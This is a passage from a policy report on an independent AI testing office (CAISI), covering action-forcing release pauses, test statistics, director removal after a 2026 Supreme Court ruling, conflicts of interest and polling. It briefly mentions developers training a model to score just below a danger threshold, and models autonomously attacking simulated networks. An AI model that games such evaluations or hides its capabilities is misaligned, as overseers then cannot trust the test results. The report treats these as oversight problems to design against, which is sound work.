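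Congress never blocked a list of military base closures in five rounds between 1988 and 2005. In the last round, the House rejected a resolution of disapproval by 324 votes to 85. But a rule that forces action can also put flawed plans into effect. The Government Accountability Office later found that the 2005 round cost about $35 billion to carry out, up from an estimated $21 billion, and would save far less than planned. Congress has since refused repeated requests for another round.

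The commissions had some advantages that an AI testing body would lack. Most legislators already agreed that some bases should close, and the bases belonged to the government. If a default stops a private company from selling its product, the company needs a way to challenge it quickly in court.

### Rules that force a decision

An action-forcing rule makes something happen by a set date, or after a specified finding, unless an official publicly decides otherwise. The five bodies had very different combinations of these rules.

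| Body | Can it start work without a request? | Who must respond? | What if nobody responds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Only after consulting its board | Nobody | Nothing |
| NTSB | Yes | Transportation Secretary, in 90 days | The recommendation stays open on a public list |
| Nuclear safety board | Yes | Energy Secretary, in 45 days | The Secretary breaks a legal deadline, but no safety measure takes effect |
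| Chemical Safety Board | Yes | Two agencies, in 180 days | The recommendation stays open |
| Base closure commissions | Only in rounds that Congress authorized | The president in about two weeks, then Congress in 45 days | Without presidential approval, the list dies; after approval, the closures go ahead |

Six rules come out of this history:

- Standing authority lets a body begin work before anyone powerful has asked for it.
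- Fixed deadlines limit how long each step can take, including the official's decision.
- A named decision-maker prevents several agencies from each waiting for another to move.
- A duty to respond in public means that an official who rejects a warning has to defend the choice later.
- A trigger attaches a consequence to a particular finding, so an official cannot quietly decide that the finding was not serious.
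- A default outcome settles what happens if the official does nothing.

The default probably matters most because it takes effect without a lawsuit. Agencies often miss legal deadlines. A court can order an agency to stop delaying, but the case may take longer than the useful life of an AI model. Because no lawsuit is needed, the default also carries the greatest risk of harm when the experts are wrong, so it should be short-lived and easy to reverse.

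### An illustrative clause for CAISI

The clause below applies these rules to AI. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes that Congress has given CAISI the right to test models and the Commerce Secretary the power to order repairs.

1. CAISI may test any frontier model without a request. Developers must provide access at least 30 days before release and keep providing it afterward.
2. CAISI keeps a short list of dangerous tasks, such as taking over a simulated company network without human help. If a model completes one in at least 5 of 20 attempts, CAISI's director must warn the Commerce Secretary and the developer within two days.
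3. The warning pauses the model's release. Within seven days, a second team makes 20 more attempts at the same task. If the model has succeeded fewer than 10 times in all 40 attempts, the pause ends.
4. Otherwise, the Secretary has 14 days from the warning to allow the release, order repairs or ask a court for a longer block. The Secretary must send written reasons to Congress that day and publish a version without dangerous details within 30 days.
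5. If the Secretary does nothing, the pause continues until day 30. It then ends unless a judge extends it. The developer can ask a judge to end it sooner.
6. If the model is already public, the Secretary must decide within five days of the warning.
7. The director may also issue a warning based on expert judgment, without a test score. This does not pause a release, but the Secretary must answer it within seven days.

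The trigger depends only on what the model can do. Good safeguards might justify releasing a model that crosses the threshold, but the Secretary would have to explain why they were good enough.

### A false alarm and a missed danger

Suppose a fairly harmless model would complete the network attack in 10% of attempts over the long run, and a dangerous one in 40%. If attempts are independent, the chance that a model with success rate *p* sets off the warning is

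P(X ≥ 5) = 1 − Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>4</sup> C(20, k) p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>20−k</sup>,

where *X* is the number of successes in 20 attempts. This gives about 4% for the harmless model and 95% for the dangerous one.

With a 4% error rate, CAISI would have nearly an even chance of issuing at least one false warning if it tested 15 harmless models a year. Using ten unrelated tasks instead of one would raise the chance of a false warning to about 36% for each model. The clause therefore has a short list and a second team. On a single task, the extra attempts cut the chance that a harmless model stays paused to about one in 300, while raising the chance of missing the dangerous model only from 5% to 6%.

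In a typical false alarm, the model succeeds in 6 of the first 20 attempts and 1 of the next 20, and the pause ends within a week. If the first result comes by day 19 of a 30-day test, the second team can finish by day 28 and the developer loses no time.

A missed danger is harder to fix. A test that understates what the model can do is a bigger worry than bad luck. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in only 3 of 20 attempts and goes on sale. Two months later CAISI reruns the task with better tools, and the model succeeds in 12. CAISI needs nobody's permission for the rerun, and the Secretary must decide within a week of the result. But the clause can't undo two months of attacks or recall published weights.

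The clause would also miss any danger not on the list. The director's right to warn on judgment alone is meant to cover those dangers. A biologist at CAISI who saw something alarming in a transcript would not have to wait for someone to design a benchmark. The Secretary could reject the warning, but only in writing.

### Would triggers freeze immature science into law?

Critics of binding triggers can point out that AI tests quickly become outdated. If Congress had written a threshold for The Last Ones, the simulated company network, into law in 2025, every new frontier model might now exceed it. Secretaries would get used to approving flagged models and would struggle to recognize a warning that mattered. A threshold can also be wrong from the start if the task is a poor guide to real attacks.

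Congress can avoid much of this by writing the procedure into law and letting CAISI set the tasks and scores. The office could review them every six months and publish its reasons for changing any threshold. Existing thresholds should stay in force until new ones replace them; otherwise, an official could disable the system by delaying the review. FAS proposes that the Government Accountability Office assess an enlarged CAISI after three years, alongside a National Academies study of its scientific rigor. Three years is about right for judging whether the procedure works, but test scores need updating sooner.

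The older bodies also show that a rule can force action without a numerical threshold. The laws governing the NTSB and the nuclear safety board specify who must respond and by when, but leave the technical judgment to experts. Congress could do the same for biological risks and loss of control, where tests are weakest, and require automatic pauses only for hacking risks, where testers have better evidence. The critics are right that a pause based on a poor biology test would be hard to defend.

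Governments can still base decisions on immature science when no triggers have been set. Officials acted against Fable 5 because of a disputed demonstration, without a published threshold. With a trigger, Anthropic would at least have known what result the government was worried about and how to challenge it.

A harder problem is that people may avoid finding what they would have to act on. A director under pressure could make the listed tasks harder, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Keeping the tasks secret and publishing any changes to the threshold would partly help. But while access remains voluntary, a developer could stop sharing its models, so the automatic pause should wait until Congress gives CAISI a legal right to test. The duty to answer can start sooner because, without any new law, the president could order the Commerce Secretary to reply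 to CAISI's warnings within 14 days.

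## How can the body stay credible when governments change?

A testing body is most likely to stay credible if Congress writes its duties into law, its testers have no financial stake in the companies they judge, and outsiders can check its results. Congress can no longer count on the traditional ban on firing without good cause to protect agency leaders, because the Supreme Court struck down one such ban in June 2026 and put most of the others in doubt.

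People could lose faith in the body if the party in power controls what it reports, if it depends on the companies it tests, or if it makes mistakes that nobody can catch. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, a body free of political pressure could still be too friendly with developers, and an honest one can still run a bad test.

### What a statute can protect

The officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports on models do not seem to have broken any law, because no law required the reports. Congress could require CAISI to test certain models and publish a summary by a fixed date. An official who wanted to withhold a finding would then have to break the law or persuade Congress to change it. An executive order could impose the same duty, but any president could cancel it.

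A statutory duty to publish a summary within 60 days of a model's release leaves a hostile official far less discretion than a duty to "promote" evaluation. Even a precise statute would not stop a president from choosing a weak director or asking Congress to cut the budget.

### Who can fire the director

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. The law allowed him to remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision on which most independent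 agencies had relied.

The Supreme Court majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises that power. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) exercises it by issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing companies. The ruling covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* that critics fear the ruling will affect technical regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

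On the same day, the court protected Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes that ruling as narrow. A new AI office could not claim a similar history.

Under *Slaughter*, Congress must trade the body's power against its independence. The court said an agency uses executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate "against private parties". A body that could order repairs or block a model would clearly use executive power. A body that only tested models with their developers' consent arguably would not, so Congress might still be able to protect its leaders from removal. But the court declined to define the limits of executive power. According to NPR, Chief Justice Roberts's examples of offices without it were the federal courts and the Federal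 Reserve, and neither resembles a testing laboratory.

Congress still has several ways to make political control harder, though all of them have weaknesses.

| Option | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Senate confirmation | Senators could reject an unqualified or partisan director | The president could still fire the director, and the post could stay empty |
| A fixed term of more than four years | An expectation that the director outlasts one president | A president could ignore it |
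| A board with members from both parties | Members who can object publicly to a buried finding | A president could dismiss the objectors |
| A quorum or supermajority rule | One party could not change the rules alone | Vacancies could stop all work |
| Job protection for a director whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | The Secretary would need a good reason to dismiss the director | The courts may not allow it |
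| A second laboratory inside Congress | The president could not fire its head | It could not give orders to companies |

Even before *Slaughter*, boards offered less protection from presidential control than people often assume. If five members serve five-year terms and one seat opens each year, a president can appoint a majority by the third year without dismissing anyone. A board's main benefit comes from limiting each party to three seats, because the other two members can tell the public when the majority suppresses a result. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss them for doing so.

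The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules to limit presidential influence, but warns that an agency might then act slowly or not at all. If an AI board needed four votes out of five, a president could stop it from acting by firing two members. Congress could avoid this by requiring a supermajority only for changes that weaken a test or raise a danger threshold. Career staff would continue to run tests and issue warnings without a vote, so the existing rules would stay in force even if the board had no members.

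Job protection for a lower-ranking director is the most promising of the legal options. The Supreme Court has twice allowed Congress to limit the removal of certain "inferior officers", who answer to a department head instead of directly to the president. *Slaughter* did not explicitly address such officers, although its reasoning casts doubt on the older cases. Courts would be more likely to uphold job protection for a CAISI director with narrow technical duties than for one who also made policy.

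Congress could instead require the president to explain a dismissal in advance. The president must already give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the watchdog inside a federal agency. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A notice rule can therefore embarrass a president, but it may not keep the director in office.

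A laboratory inside Congress would avoid the problem of presidential removal. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Chief Justice Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". The laboratory could rerun some of CAISI's tests and report to both parties. It could not order a company to fix a model, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It would also depend on support from Congress, which the Office of Technology Assessment lost.

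For an office with 30 days to test a model, the delays caused by a board would probably outweigh the gain in independence. A single director with a narrow statutory duty to publish seems a better choice, with a second laboratory to check the work.

### Keeping unrelated aims out

Many conservatives worry that a later administration will use a permanent testing office to pursue diversity policies. Mahmood gives two examples from the Biden years. In its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, NIST told developers how to deal with "harmful biases" against demographic groups. In a 2024 memorandum, Biden tried to have CAISI's predecessor run voluntary tests for discrimination and bias. Mahmood concedes that the office never worked on diversity initiatives, so his examples show outside pressure on the office more than a change in its work.

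The concern is reasonable, and Democrats have a similar one. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asks CAISI to check Chinese models for Chinese Communist Party bias. That may be a sensible security task, but it is also a test of political content, and a future official could ask for the same test of an American company's model. A law that banned only one party's political tests would soon lose bipartisan support.

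Congress could limit the office to a list of dangers that both parties already accept, such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. But Mahmood also wants the office to be able to take on new roles without new legislation, and that flexibility could allow projects he opposes. Congress could let the director add a danger only after publishing evidence that it could kill many people or cause very large losses. That standard would cover a new kind of weapon but not a disagreement about a model's political opinions. Agencies could check AI systems for discrimination in hiring or lending under the laws they already enforce.

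### Testers who come from AI companies

The people who know most about frontier models often come from the companies that build them, and many will want to return. A tester who still owns shares in a developer can lose money by reporting a flaw in its models, and one who hopes to work there may hesitate to criticize it.

Federal law already covers many conflicts of interest. A criminal statute bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances or the finances of a company with which they are negotiating a job. Ethics rules generally bar new employees from working on specific matters involving a former employer for a year, unless their agency makes an exception. The period is two years if the employer gave them an unusual payment of more than $10,000 before they joined the government.

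Some safety agencies go further. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission bars many of its staff from owning shares in the nuclear companies on a list it maintains, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar limits on shares in companies it regulates. Both rules protect against a general bias toward the industry as well as conflicts of interest in individual cases.

Strict rules are expensive for recruits from AI companies, whose pay often includes shares. If an engineer has to sell $3 million of shares to join CAISI and the company then doubles in value, the engineer has given up another $3 million, more than 15 years' pay at the ordinary federal ceiling. Shares in a private company may also be hard to sell. The government can let officials who must sell postpone their capital gains tax if they put the money into permitted investments, such as diversified funds. Special government employees,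 the part-time category that Mahmood proposes for his Tech Force Reserve, do not qualify for this deferral.

Keeping staff away from their former employer's models is less of a burden, but it would still strain a small office. In the twelve-person team described earlier, four people run the capability tests. If two of them came from the same developer, only two would be left to test that company's models.

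CAISI staff who score models and decide what to report should hold no shares in any AI developer. CAISI could let the engineers who build its software keep theirs if they never work on testing a particular company's models. No one seems to have measured how many candidates either rule would deter, so CAISI should ask people who decline job offers why.

Rules about where testers can work after they leave are harder to get right. Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they worked on personally and substantially, but they may usually work for that company. A one-year ban on joining any tested developer would remove a temptation to be lenient. But some Tech Force fellows serve for only a year, and a ban that long might keep them from applying. The office could start by publishing how many testers leave to join each developer, which would at least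 reveal a pattern.

### Access that companies can withdraw

Taxpayers fund CAISI, so no company can threaten its budget. But a company can end its voluntary agreement with CAISI after a harsh report. Anthropic invited METR back after critical reviews, but companies may not treat CAISI the same way because, unlike METR, it is part of the department that imposes export controls.

All the model evaluations that CAISI has published under its current name concern Chinese models. An outsider could read this as reluctance to offend the American companies that provide access, or as obedience to a White House that wants to beat China. The published record fits both explanations, which hurts CAISI's credibility even if neither is true.

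A legal right to test would solve most of the access problem. Until Congress provides one, CAISI could publish a list of the models it asked to test, the date it received each one, and any refusals. That would make a quiet withdrawal impossible without revealing technical secrets. The agreements should also let companies correct factual errors and remove trade secrets, but not veto conclusions.

If developers ever pay for testing, the flat fee and the auditor clearinghouse described earlier would help keep testers independent of them.

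### Letting outsiders find mistakes

Even an honest office can make mistakes, and secrecy makes them harder to find. The easiest remedy is for CAISI to publish its methods. Without releasing the tasks, it can explain how it chose them, how many attempts it made, which tools it gave the model and how it calculated uncertainty.

Outside laboratories should also repeat some of the tests, with enough attempts to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose CAISI records 12 successes in 20 attempts and another laboratory records 6 in 20. If the model's true success rate were the same in both places, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. If each laboratory made 80 attempts and still recorded success rates of 60% and 30%, chance would produce such a gap only about once in 5,000 comparisons. The laboratories would then know to look for a difference in their set-ups.

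A second laboratory that runs the same flawed task will repeat the mistake, so it should also use its own tasks, as Britain's institute did with GLM-5.2.

The official who sets a danger threshold should not also decide whether a model has crossed it. The NSA director appears to do both under Executive Order 14409, an arrangement that Liu's memo for the Federation of American Scientists objects to. An official with both powers could adjust the threshold after seeing a score, to spare a favored company or catch a disfavored one. Liu proposes having a federally funded laboratory run the tests, which would help. An easier first step would be to deposit each classified threshold with an outside reviewer before testers receive the model.

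The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would be well suited to check whether CAISI and the NSA followed their own procedures and treated companies alike. It works for Congress, and the president cannot remove its head, who serves a single 15-year term. It also has a legal right to most agency records. However, GAO would need to hire or borrow specialists to judge the tests themselves, and its recommendations are not binding. Its reviews usually take months, so they could improve later decisions but would rarely finish in time to change the one under review.

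Reviewers need to see more than the public does. Mahmood's proposed quarterly report would have a classified annex, and Congress could apply the same idea to individual models. The hypothetical system below has three layers.

| Layer | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Everyone | The model and version, the dangers tested, the number of attempts, a comparison with a known model, and what nobody tested |
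| Restricted report | The developer, outside laboratories under confidentiality agreements, and allied institutes | Detailed methods, selected transcripts and safeguard failures |
| Classified annex | Cleared officials, congressional committees and GAO | Weapons information, secret thresholds and tasks that reveal intelligence |

The body should publish its public summary unless the director gives GAO a written reason for withholding it. Some delay is reasonable when a finding describes a flaw that attackers could use. Software security researchers often give companies about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, and a similar limit would work here. The summary should also say when officials removed something important, as METR did in its report on OpenAI. Readers could then tell whether a result looks reassuring only because officials cut the bad news.

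### What voters in both parties want

Polls consistently find that most Democrats and most Republicans want somebody to test AI before release. The numbers depend on what the pollster asks.

| Survey | People asked | What they favored | Overall | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Government safety testing | 59% | 56% | 65% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | The same voters | Required instead of voluntary review | 65% | 70% | 62% |
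| ARI, May 2026 | About 750 Republican voters | Mandatory testing | n/a | Not asked | 71% |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | A government test for AI that makes important decisions | 79% | 81% | 84% |

AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes the poll question closest to CAISI's work. AIPI, an advocacy group, told voters that government experts were testing advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. It gave them an argument on each side, then asked, "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" Only 23% opposed it. The poll sampled about 350 people from each party, so the nine-point gap between the parties could be due to chance.

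The survey of Republicans by ARI (2026), which campaigns for AI safety rules, shows how much the answer choices matter. According to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026), 71% chose mandatory testing, 17% chose voluntary testing and 12% chose none. In another question, respondents could choose a review like the one for new medicines, government approval before release, or neither. On that question, 91% chose one of the two compulsory options, probably because there was no voluntary one. The Hill also describes the testing as independent, which doesn't necessarily mean that the government does it.

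*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, which gave people a briefing and arguments from both sides. Majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, but 79% still favored a test. However, the question was about AI used in areas such as hiring and health care, and the program compared the approach to testing new drugs, which most people already accept.

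This survey also has the best evidence that support can outlast a change of government. The test had 81% support in 2024 under President Biden and 79% in 2025 under President Trump. Trust in the government as a regulator has been much less stable. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that between 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Voters seem to want testing whoever is president, but they trust the government more when their own party runs it. That is a strong practical argument for letting outsiders check the results.

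Public distrust of AI companies gives the body some room to act. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders, and that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that the poll surveyed 1,202 adults, 69% of whom also wanted to stay ahead of China. The poll does not show how people would rank safety against that competition.

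The issue could still become partisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's early 2026 survey, *AI Topline* (2026), 77% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found in September that Democrats had a significant advantage on the subject. That gives Republicans a reason to attack Democratic proposals and Democrats a reason to prolong the dispute. A December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, reported by Balara (2025), found broad support for caution but little agreement about who should regulate.

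None of these polls measures support for a testing office after it has delayed a popular product or accused a well-liked company. They also don't cover how much tax money people would spend, or whether a president should be able to fire the director. A more useful survey would describe the same test to everyone but tell a random half that the Trump administration would run it, and the other half that a Democratic administration would. It could then repeat the question, adding that outside scientists would check the results. If the gap between the parties narrowed, legislators would have direct evidence that independent checks can win voters' trust.
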